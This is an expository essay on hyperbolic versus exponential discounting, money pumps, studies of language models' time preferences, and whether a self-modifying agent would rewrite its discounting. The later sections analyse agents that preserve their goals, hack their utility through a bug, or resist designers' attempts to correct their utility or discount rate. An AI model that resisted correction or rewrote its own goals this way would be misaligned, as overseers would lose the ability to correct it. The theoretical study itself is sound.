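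The observer in these theorems already knows the agent's discount function and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. An observer who must also infer these has more possible explanations for the agent's choices. The lunch program reaches definite conclusions partly because its designers decided in advance which things could have utility and how much.

The theorems also apply to only one environment at a time, and a well-chosen second environment can distinguish between explanations that fit the first. For example, we could offer the gym-goer a choice at the start between a membership with compulsory exercise and one that forbids exercise. With the original rewards, these are worth 1 and −1, so the gym-goer chooses compulsory exercise. With the alternative rewards, they are worth 0.5 and 1, so it chooses the membership that forbids exercise.

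Economists also restrict utilities before estimating discount functions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents and shows that, under such restrictions, only finitely many pairs of β and δ can fit the data. With a limited sample, researchers can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, and the product alone does not show whether the agent is time-consistent. A product of 0.45 could come from β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, in which case the agent plans to wait for the 30 but then takes the 16. It could also come from an exponential agent with γ = 0.45, which never plans to wait.

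### Asking language models about money

Researchers can ask language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to choose between sooner and later payments thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by this sum gave the discount weight for that delay.

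A hyperbola closely fitted the discount weights of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as scores on a general knowledge test rose. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only models with consistent curves.

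They also infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone does not support this, because the weight depends on the discount parameter k. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbola gives a payment five years away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential curve that falls by 1% a month gives it 0.55.

A model could also produce a perfect hyperbola in a simpler way, by working out a fair price for waiting without compounding the interest. In place of $1,000 now, a hyperbolic agent accepts $1,000 × (1 + kn) after n months, which is the formula for simple interest. At 5% a month, this is $1,600 after a year and $4,000 after five years. Compound interest at the same rate gives about $1,800 and $18,700, and produces an exponential curve. Enke and colleagues found that difficult arithmetic has a similar effect in people. *EconEvals* (2025) included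 a useful check. Some of its prompts stated an interest rate and tested whether the model chose correctly for a user. Its main questions offered a choice between $100 now and another sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of them.

### Conflicting estimates of patience

Other studies disagree about how patient language models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to answers from 217 settings, with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard 27-question survey. The models they tested had k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people.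 If k is measured per day, a payment 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for the models and 43% for people. The survey estimates k without testing whether a hyperbola is the right curve, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard as an open question for language models. Asking the models to reason step by step made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

*Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated the quasi-hyperbolic parameters of seven models and compared them with survey results from 53 countries. The models were among the most patient, but some estimates make little economic sense. Four models had δ above 1, which means a payment gains value as it moves further into the future. Google's Gemini had a median β of 1.13. If it reapplied those weights each day, any reversal would be from the smaller, sooner payment to the larger, later one.

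Some models do not have a stable preference to measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small earlier and later payments and asked at which question they would switch to the later payment. They repeated this with prompts that gave the model a role, such as a finance minister or a disaster survivor, or told it to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, changed their answers almost as much as the list allowed when told to favor the future or the present. Some of the others gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it sometimes discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The smooth hyperbola that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o may therefore depend on how they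 asked the questions.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a payment today and a larger one of about $25, $55 or $85 later. Any agent that discounts should choose the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises, and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several designed to reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Fitting an exponential or a hyperbola to such answers would give a value of γ or k, but that value would be a poor measure of how the model discounts.

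An agent's choices can also depend on how the questions are presented. The preferences of GPT-4o and a smaller version were stable when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. But the researchers tested choices between many kinds of outcome and did not refit the discount curve. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) looked at discounting in particular and found that an earlier GPT model was more patient in languages that mark the future less strongly in their grammar. Its estimated annual discount rate was between 172% and 195% in those languages, and between 195% and 221% in the others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models often valued identical investment portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed.

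Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models understood the timing of payments. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and stated a deadline by which the money was needed. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment arrives in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the larger one about half the time, and its answers depended on the order of the options. Without a deadline, the order did not affect its preference. Several larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly in at least 95% of cases.

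*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) shifted Qwen3-4B's advice about taking money now or later by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it ran. The numbers came from comparing short-term and long-term answers to a different kind of question. The test used 768 combinations of amounts and delays. At the best setting, the method made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher.

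A language model's answers about delayed payments don't measure the discount factor used in training, which applies to the rewards the model earns during reinforcement learning. The model receives no such reward when it answers a question about $1,000 in a year's time. It may be reproducing what people have written about money, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the training text is a major reason why different models have similar values. So a model trained without any discounting could still give hyperbolic answers.

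### Asking again as the dates approach

All these studies of money use answers about delays measured from a single moment. In Halevy's terms, such answers test only stationarity, so even answers that fit a hyperbola perfectly do not show that a model would reverse its choices as the dates approach.

A later prompt can test whether a language model's choices are time consistent only if it states the current date and keeps the payments on their original dates. In a new conversation, the model normally has no information about its earlier answer or how much time has passed, so repeating the identical prompt a month later should produce the same answer, apart from random variation.

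The closest experiments copy the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran 19,200 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. At each step, they told the model how many minutes had passed and let it take a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extends the test to eight models and 84,540 trials. The models took the smaller reward in 14,025 of these trials, or about 17%.

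These models tracked the passage of time, at least within the story. But the test cannot produce the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts, because the smaller reward is available immediately at every step. Its value stays at 1, while the reward of 2 becomes more valuable as it gets closer. An agent that prefers to wait at the first step should therefore prefer to wait at every later one, whether its sliding discount function is exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic. In the larger study, the models took the smaller reward at the first step in only about 6% of trials, so more than half of the early endings came at later steps, which discounting alone cannot explain.

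The roles in the prompts explain much of the behaviour. In the Gemini study, the odds of taking the marshmallow at any given step were 66 times higher when the prompt described the model as a child than as an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the stated craving for sweets, almost every trial ended with the larger reward. Bogdanov and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons also matched their roles, with "children" mostly citing impulse and "seniors" mostly weighing costs and benefits.

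Researchers could test time consistency directly by asking a model to choose between $16 on one date and $30 the next day, while both dates are still ahead. They would then tell the model that the first date has arrived and nothing else has changed, and ask again. They could ask the second question with and without the first answer in the conversation, since a model that can read its earlier choice may repeat it only for consistency. On the later date, they could also offer new payments with the original delays, as Halevy did with his students, to check whether the model applies the same discount curve from the new date. None of the studies described here ran such a test, and possibly no published study has.

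## Whether time-inconsistent preferences are irrational

Economists often call preference reversals irrational because a trader can exploit them. Suppose the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 holds a claim to 16 units on day 1. On day 0 it values that claim at 8 and a claim to 30 units on day 2 at 10, so it pays 1 unit to exchange the first claim for the second. On day 1 it values the claim to 30 at 15, so it pays another 0.5 to get the 16 back. It now has its original claim but has paid 1.5 in fees, which leaves it with 14.5 instead of 16. The trader could have charged almost 2 for the first exchange and almost 1 for the second.

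Philosophers call this a money pump. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, explains why the loss is worse than the ordinary losses of an impatient agent. Any agent that discounts, even exponentially, sometimes gives up a larger reward for a smaller, earlier one, but at least the self that makes the choice prefers it. A money pump leaves the agent with less on some days and more on none, so all of its selves would have preferred to refuse both exchanges. An exponential agent avoids the money pump because, if it is patient enough to make the first exchange, it never wants to reverse it.

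The agent in this example is naive. A sophisticated agent works back from day 1 and sees that it would then pay to get the 16 back. By its day-0 weights, making both exchanges is worth 15.5/2 − 1 = 6.75, which is less than the 8 it gets by refusing, so it refuses and keeps its 16. This version of the argument therefore counts against naive planning, not hyperbolic weights.

### A trap that foresight does not avoid

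Refusing the first exchange protects the agent only because it then doesn't have the 30 it would otherwise hand back. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes a pair of trades in which refusing the first doesn't protect the agent. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday at only 0.2. On Monday she can give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, whether or not she made the first trade, she can give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. The table gives the value of each outcome in Wednesday units.

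| Trades accepted | Wednesday | Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| First only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Second only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On Tuesday, Alice gains 2 by accepting the second trade, whatever she did on Monday. If she foresees this on Monday, she is choosing between 90 for both trades and 86 for the second alone, so she still accepts the first. As Ahmed notes, foresight makes no difference. She ends up with 50 on each day, although on both Monday and Tuesday she would rather have 60 on each. Alice's two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by one choice whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it.

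Ahmed admits that his discount rates are unrealistically dramatic, but a money pump also works with the ordinary hyperbola with k = 1. Suppose the agent expects 40 units on day 1 and 40 on day 2. On day 0 it can exchange 18 day-1 units for 30 more day-2 units. On day 1 it can exchange 31 day-2 units for 16 more day-1 units. A sophisticated agent accepts both trades and ends up with 38 units on day 1 and 39 on day 2. On day 0 it values this outcome at 32, compared with 31 for the second trade alone and 33.3 for neither. Sophistication therefore protects an inconsistent agent from some money pumps but not all.

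### How the exponential became a standard

Paul Samuelson did not present exponential discounting as a requirement of reason. Miller and Yampolskiy quote his 1937 remark on the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, adds that Samuelson doubted we could learn much from the agent he had described and rejected any use of the model in ethical judgments about policy. But the formula's origins do not settle whether it is correct. Strotz's proof later gave economists a new reason to prefer it, and at least one textbook now lists its assumptions as axioms of rationality.

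Callender constructs the best argument he can for this standard before rejecting it. The argument is that preferences should have two of the three properties Halevy distinguished. They should be time invariant, because a date alone is no reason to care more or less about a reward, and time consistent, because inconsistency allows exploitation. Only exponential discounting has both properties.

One of his objections is that exploiting the agent requires knowing that it will change its mind and at what prices. We rarely meet people who know this, so it may be reasonable to ignore the risk. But the hyperbolic agent with 40 units on each day could lose to a dealer who knows nothing about it. If the dealer offers the same two trades once on each day, the agent accepts only the first on day 0 and only the second on day 1. The dealer needs only a gap between buying and selling prices, which most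 dealers have.

Callender also argues that consistency is too demanding a requirement for people whose tastes, knowledge and values change. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. Time invariance has a similar problem, because people age and have less time left to live, which are good reasons to value things differently.

This defence applies less well to the reversal between 16 and 30, where one day passes and the agent learns nothing new. Callender grants that exponential discounting may be the right standard when so little changes, as between setting an alarm at night and hearing it in the morning, though he suspects such cases are rare. He also cites Sozou's work on unknown hazards as evidence that hyperbolic discounting can be rational, but that work does not justify preference reversals.

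*‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021), a reply to Callender, accepts that if any discounting is rational, non-exponential discounting can be too, but argues that the right standard is not to discount at all. On that view, the exponential agent is also irrational, even though its preferences are consistent over time.

### Reasons for discounting that do not give an exponential

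Ahmed uses exploitation to challenge one justification for impatience. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we can reasonably care less about our distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits connect us to the person we will be then. But these connections fade at different rates. Suppose Alice loses 50% of her memories and 20% of her character traits each day, and weights them equally. A reward then keeps 68% of its value when it moves from one day away to two, and 72% when it moves from two days away to three. Her discounting is an average of two different exponentials, which is not exponential, so she can be exploited if she applies the same curve afresh each day.

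Alice could escape by becoming more patient as she ages, as an agent with hyperbolic weights on fixed dates does. Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory because he sees no reason why having lived longer should change how much she cares about tomorrow. Podgorski replies that the change only has to be permissible, so it needs no such reason. The change may also have another explanation. If Alice expects to change less between Monday and Tuesday than between Friday and Saturday, then by Parfit's own argument she should discount less on Monday.

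The case against hyperbolic weights needs a separate argument for time invariance. Without one, we cannot call an agent irrational on day 0 for weights it may never apply again.

### One agent or a series of agents

Miller and Yampolskiy also deny that reapplying the weights is irrational. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the one it ranks highest. The hyperbolic agent does this on day 0 and again on day 1. Its two rankings conflict, but so can the rankings of two rational people. Alice's case supports the comparison, since two rational strangers in a prisoner's dilemma would also end up with an outcome that both dislike.

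The economists' definition covers preferences at a single time, so this argument cannot show that rationality demands nothing more over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) gives an example of behaviour that the definition allows. You pay a nickel to swap your banana for my apple, then pay another nickel to swap back. You may have followed your preferences each time, but you seem to have done something foolish.

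Hedden gives a more developed defence in *Time-Slice Rationality*, where he holds that what you ought to think at one time does not depend directly on what you think at other times. He imagines a teleporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence without deciding whether either is the same person as the original. If rationality required people to match their earlier attitudes, we would have to settle that question first. Hedden also argues that being rational means making sense from your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state, so your past and future attitudes matter only if they affect that state.

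The obvious counterexample is a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Hedden answers that the same evidence always calls for the same beliefs, so the physicist must be wrong at some of those times, and we need no rule against changing his mind. This answer is harder to apply to discounting because it would require a single correct set of preferences, whereas the usual case for allowing hyperbolic weights is that people may differ in how patient they are. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) also objects that rationality includes at least one requirement over time, which is to fill in the details of our partial plans.

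This view implies that no self in a money pump has made a mistake. Podgorski reports an argument from Isaac Levi and Hedden that exploitation indicates irrationality only if the agent controls all the relevant choices at one time. Alice never controls both of her choices at once. If she could make both on Monday, she would accept the first trade, refuse the second and get an outcome worth 112.

Richard Pettigrew, whom Podgorski also discusses, defends exploitable preferences by arguing that no alternative preferences do at least as well by every self's standards in every situation. For example, an agent that weighted all days equally would avoid the money pump. But if its only decision were between 16 now and 30 tomorrow, it would wait, and the hyperbolic agent's day-1 self would consider that a worse choice. However, this test makes it very hard for any preferences to count as irrational.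 Even a person who pays to swap fruit back and forth would pass, because stable preferences would sometimes give that person the less favored fruit.

Doody tries to explain why such behaviour seems irrational even if Hedden is right. In one example, a game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in a box with a beach holiday, then comes to prefer the skiing holiday in the other box and takes that, losing the voucher. In another, the contestant does not know which holiday is in which box, bets the voucher on the more likely one and loses it through bad luck. Only the first contestant seems irrational. According to Doody, this is because people want to tell flattering stories about themselves, and the first contestant could have hidden the change of mind by taking the box with the voucher, while the second had no way to hide the lost bet. If this is correct, our reaction to money pumps is partly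 a judgment about who would make a reliable partner, and is weak evidence about what rationality requires. Doody therefore advises against fully trusting our intuitions about agents with no social desires.

### Keeping to a plan by resolve

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent can also be resolute, keeping to its plan even when its later weights favor something else. A resolute agent needs neither exponential weights nor a device that removes its options. If Alice resolves on Monday to refuse both trades and does so, she keeps 60 units each day. She gets 108 instead of 90 by her Monday weights, and 72 instead of 60 by her Tuesday weights.

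Whether both selves benefit depends on which plan she adopts. Her favourite plan on Monday is to accept only the first trade, but that is worth 58 to her on Tuesday, less than the 60 she would have without any resolve. Similarly, in the choice between 16 and 30, the day-1 self prefers the 16, so an appeal to the interests of both selves cannot persuade it to wait.

Even Alice has to keep her resolve on Tuesday. By then she has already refused the first trade, and nothing she does can change what happened on Monday. Accepting the second trade would give her 74 instead of 72. DiGiovanni similarly objects in *Against dynamic consistency* that people confuse intentions with commitments. An agent that could still have decided otherwise has not bound itself, so it may be giving something up for a benefit that its intention did not produce.

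A defender of resolve can reply that Alice refused the first trade only because she correctly expected to refuse the second, so agents with her disposition do better than agents without it. This is a good reason to want the disposition on Monday, but it does not show that refusing is the better act on Tuesday. If Alice also cared about keeping her plans, and on Tuesday this mattered to her more than 2 Wednesday units, refusing the second trade would be her best choice by that day's weights.

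## Whether an agent would rewrite its own discounting

People cannot change at will how they discount the future, but a program with access to its own code might be able to. A program with hyperbolic discounting would have a reason to do so, because its inconsistency loses it rewards. In the choice between 16 units of utility on day 1 and 30 on day 2, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 expects on day 0 to end up with the 16, which it values at 8, although it values the 30 at 10. It is commonly claimed that such an agent would make its discounting exponential, but it would usually choose a different change.

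### Fixing the weights to dates

To get the 30, the agent needs its day-1 self to compare 8 with 10, as it does on day 0. Miller and Yampolskiy give a change that achieves this. The agent replaces 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where t is still the delay from the present and m is the number of days since the change. On day 1, m is 1, so the 16 has a weight of 1/2 and the 30 has a weight of 1/3, and the agent waits. The curve has stopped sliding, and each date keeps the weight it had on the day of the change. By Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13, an agent with such weights is time consistent, so its later selves have no wish to undo the change.

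Suppose the agent instead rewrites itself on day 0 to discount exponentially with γ = 0.5, which matches its hyperbolic discounting for the first day of delay. It then values the payments at 8 and 7.5, and on day 1 it takes the payment of 16.

| Discounting after day 0 | 16 on day 1 | 30 one day later | Choice on day 1 | Worth by the original day-0 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1/(1 + t) | 16 | 15 | 16 | 8 |
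| Frozen, 1/(1 + t + m) | 8 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 8 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 16 | 27 | 30 | 10 |

An exponential with γ above 16/30 does as well as frozen weights here, but only because there is a single choice. Suppose the agent will choose between 22 on day 1 and 30 on day 2, and later between 24 on day 10 and 30 on day 11. Under its day-0 weights, the first two rewards are worth 11 and 10, and the second two are worth 2.18 and 2.5, so it wants to take the 22 in the first choice and wait for the 30 in the second. An exponential agent takes the 22 only if γ is below 0.73 and waits in the second choice only if γ is above 0.8, so no single γ produces both choices, as frozen weights would.

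At every later step, the frozen agent takes the action that is best by its day-0 weights, so no other rewriting can do better by those weights. An exponential agent can do equally well in some environments. But with each extra day of delay, a reward keeps a constant share of its value under the exponential and a rising share under the hyperbola, so we can always find a pair of choices that the exponential gets wrong.

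An agent that freezes its weights can also still act on new information, which it could not do if it had removed the option of taking the 16. If it learns on day 1 that the 30 has only a 50% chance of arriving, it values the 30 at 5 and the 16 at 8, so it takes the 16, as its day-0 self would have wanted.

### What the frozen agent becomes

In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski (2012) reaches the same view as Miller and Yampolskiy. A hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and would then discount less and less steeply for the rest of its life. With k = 1, a reward considered m days after the change loses half its value over a delay of m + 1 days. That delay is 1 day on day 0, 11 days on day 10 and 101 days on day 100. Offered 16 immediately or 30 a day later, the agent takes the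 16 on day 0. If it gets the same offer on day 1, it waits, because the later payment is then worth 20 immediate units.

The result depends on the shape of the weights the agent freezes. The table uses the parameters from the four discount functions introduced at the start.

| Discounting before the change | Frozen weights on days 1, 2, 3 | Behaviour from day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | The same as before |
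| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | More patient every day |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 | Exponential, with γ = 0.9 |
| Constant-horizon, H = 2 | 1, 0, 0 | Indifferent to everything after day 1 |

The common claim is therefore correct for quasi-hyperbolic agents, because their weights fall exponentially after the first step and freezing removes the extra drop that would otherwise return every day. The constant-horizon agent shows designers a risk of freezing. Judged by its present weights, the agent loses nothing by freezing them, but two days later it no longer has any preferences.

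The day of the change matters too. A hyperbolic agent that can first modify itself on day 1 freezes the weights it has that day, and takes the 16. Two copies that freeze their weights ten days apart will disagree about some choices from then on, though less and less. On day 10, the first copy gives a reward one day away 92% of the weight of an immediate one, while the second, which has just frozen its weights, gives it 50%. By day 100, both figures are about 99%. For the same reason, m has to count from the change. Miller and Yampolskiy at one point describe the new preferences as depending on the time since the agent's creation, but that matches the agent's weights at the time of the change only if it changes itself on the day it is created.

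The LessWrong post also describes a second way to become consistent, in which the present self accepts its future selves' preferences instead of imposing its own. An agent that expects to discount steeply tomorrow can decide to discount steeply between distant dates as well, which leads to a constant rate. abramdemski notes that any rate would then be self-consistent, including one so steep that only the present counts. The post offers this as a guess about people, who cannot easily force their future selves to be patient. An agent that can rewrite its weights can do so easily, and it would lose 2 units, measured by the day-0 weights, if it accepted the day-1 self's preference for the 16.

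### When an exponential might still be the better choice

An agent needs a record of m to use the formula 1/(1 + t + m). An agent with no clock, in an environment that gives no sign of the date, has to use the same rule every day, and among such rules only exponential weights are time consistent. It would still use its present weights to choose γ. In the example with two choices, an agent with γ below 0.73 takes both earlier payments, which are together worth 13.18 on day 0. With γ above 0.8, it waits both times, and the later payments are together worth 12.5. Frozen weights would bring 13.5, so the agent loses at least 0.32 by having no clock.

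Limited memory has a similar effect. If the environment does not change with time, an exponential agent can store one value for each state, while a frozen hyperbolic agent needs one for each state and date. If storing and computing the extra values takes resources worth more to the agent than the values themselves, a well-chosen exponential is better even by the agent's present weights.

Borrowing and lending at a fixed interest rate can also make an agent's choices about money exponential, without any rewriting. If the payments are in money and the rate is 10% a day, the hyperbolic agent can choose the 30 due on day 2 and borrow 27.27 against it on day 1. That is more than the 16 it could take on day 1, so it waits and never reverses its choice between the two payments. Its discount weights are unchanged, however, and it may still abandon its plan for when to spend the money. The running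 example is in units of utility, which the agent cannot borrow.

### Reweighting the heads of a trained agent

An agent like the one that Fedus and colleagues built, which averages values learned for many exponential discount factors, could freeze its discounting by changing only the weights in that average. Let head i have discount factor γᵢ and weight wᵢ. On day 0, the agent's weight for a reward due on day s + t is

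Σ wᵢγᵢ^(s + t) = Σ (wᵢγᵢ^s) γᵢ^t.

The right-hand side is the weight that the agent gives on day s to a reward t days away if it has multiplied each wᵢ by γᵢ^s. To keep its day-0 weights, the agent therefore multiplies each head's weight by that head's discount factor once per step. With a continuous range of factors and equal starting weights, the sum becomes

∫ γ^s γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + s + t),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is Miller and Yampolskiy's formula with s in place of m. It is also the calculation by which Sozou's agent revises its hazard after surviving s days, except that here the agent has learned nothing about its environment and is only holding to its earlier weights.

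With ten equally weighted heads whose factors run from 0.05 to 0.95, one round of reweighting makes the agent wait on day 1, when it values the payments at 8 and 9.98. After ten steps the head with a factor of 0.95 has 69% of the weight, and after fifty it has more than 99%. From then on the agent is almost exactly exponential with γ = 0.95, while a true frozen hyperbola would keep flattening. A program with finitely many heads would therefore eventually become nearly exponential, because its most patient head would gain almost all the weight.

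Changing the weights alone is not enough. The frozen agent may take the 16 when offered it on day 0 but wait when given the same offer on day 1, so its policy must depend on elapsed time. Each head estimates the value of following that policy, so its estimates must also depend on elapsed time. One solution is to give the network the number of elapsed steps as an input and train every head on the action that the reweighted average will favor at the next step.

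If the agent skipped this retraining, its heads would keep predicting its old behaviour. Suppose they have correctly learned that the agent takes the 16 on day 1. They then value reaching that choice at 16γ, which averages 8. If the agent can receive 9 units by ending the game on day 0, it does so, even though with its new weights it would have waited on day 1 for a payment worth 10.

### What the agent must foresee, and how it must judge

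The agent changes its discounting only if it expects its preferences to reverse, can prevent the reversal, and judges the result by its present weights. A naive agent doesn't expect the reversal, so it would give up nothing to make the change. A sophisticated agent would give up as many as 2 units on day 0, as it would for any other commitment to wait.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent cannot be content with a future self that will choose differently, because if it were, it would already share that self's preferences. This establishes that the agent would accept a change that required no sacrifice, but not that it would make one that did. An agent can dislike an outcome and still be unwilling to give up what it would take to prevent it.

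The importance of judging by present weights is clearest in the related problem of an agent that can change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The paper compares three ways of evaluating such actions.

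A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to win. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future actions as if modifying itself had no effect on them. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and predicts the effects of a modification correctly. It would not use the bug this way, because it would win fewer games with its utility fixed at 1.

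The same distinctions apply to discounting. An agent that scored a new discount function by that function's own weights would stop discounting, since the 30 is worth 30 without discounting and only 10 with its present weights. An agent that ignored the effects of the change would have no reason to prefer frozen weights to any others. Only realistic evaluation leads the agent to freeze its present weights.

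### Preserving goals by changing the discount rule

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, gives the reason: "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". A later version of the system with a different utility function would pursue something else. This seems to predict that a hyperbolic agent will not change its discounting.

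However, that agent will also have a successor with different aims if it does nothing, because its day-1 self prefers the 16. If the agent's goal is its present ranking of outcomes on fixed dates, Omohundro's argument gives it a reason to rewrite the rule that produces tomorrow's ranking. The argument gives it a reason to protect the rule only if its goal is to restart the same discount curve each day, and an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards weighted by the day-0 curve does not have that goal.

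Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, two of which are relevant here. If a system's utility function takes up too much storage, the system may delete the parts it does not expect to use. It may also add a desire for revenge that would leave it worse off, and show this to an opponent as a deterrent. The third exception is a utility function that rewards changes to itself, which Omohundro considers an unlikely design. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the deterrence example. If an agent will change its preferences to improve how others behave, and its later selves are in some sense others, it may also change its preferences to improve how those later selves behave. The comparison is loose, because deterrence works only if the opponent can see the change, whereas an agent whose day-1 preferences are frozen waits for the 30 without having to be persuaded.

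Omohundro also explains why the claim about exponential discounting is appealing. He argues that a self-improving system will look for ways others could exploit it and remove them if doing so takes few enough resources. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. The money pump that works on a naive hyperbolic agent exploits a similar weakness. Frozen discount weights remove this weakness as completely as exponential ones do, because the agent no longer wants to reverse its first exchange.

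The formal results on goal preservation assume exponential discounting, so they do not cover agents that discount hyperbolically. Everitt and colleagues show in Theorem 16 that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. The theorem applies only to a perfect optimiser whose beliefs and utility do not depend directly on whether it has modified itself. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

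*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) concludes that an agent will not modify its "utility function or temporal discount". The paper's general framework allows any sliding discount function whose weights have a finite sum, including hyperbolas of the form 1/(1 + t)^p with p slightly above 1. But for the proof about self-modification, Hibbard replaces this function with a constant factor γ. He supposes that some modified policy is better than the original and compares the two one step into the future. There, γ cancels from both sides of the comparison, so the modified policy must still be better. This contradicts the assumption that the original agent always chooses the best policy.

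Hyperbolic weights do not cancel in the proof. On day 0, waiting for the reward of 30 is worth 10, while the original agent's policy is worth 8. Under the weights the original agent would use one step later, waiting is worth 15 and its own policy 16. The proof's contradiction therefore does not arise, and the agent can gain by changing its discounting. Hibbard's conclusion holds for the exponential agent in the proof but fails for most of the agents in the general framework.

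An agent that has frozen its discount weights will prefer to keep them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent resists attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. A designer who wanted an agent to remain impatient would face the same resistance once the agent had frozen its weights, while the agent became more patient every day.

### An exponential agent with the wrong rate

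An agent may have no reason to correct a discount rate that its designers consider wrong. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study exponential agents with several kinds of flaw, and call an agent "impatient" if its discount factor γ is below the correct factor γ*. For an impatient agent that is otherwise a perfect optimiser, they prove the same limit on its loss whether or not it can modify itself. Judged by its own γ, the agent has nothing to correct, and because its preferences stay consistent over time, the error does not grow.

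The error can be large from the start. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven steps with a reward of 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent takes the first. If the correct factor is 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so that choice loses 86.4. Tětek and colleagues' limit for these two factors is about 87.

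Self-modification does much more harm to an agent that optimises imperfectly. Suppose an agent may lose up to ε of discounted value through poor choices. A loss that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much at the first step, so it can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

without exceeding the allowance, up to the total of 1/(1 − γ) that the agent could ever earn. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit reaches this total of 10 by step 67. With γ = 0.5 it reaches the total, which is then 2, by step 9. These are worst cases, and the agent need not do this badly. But an impatient agent can be careless about modifications whose effects come late.

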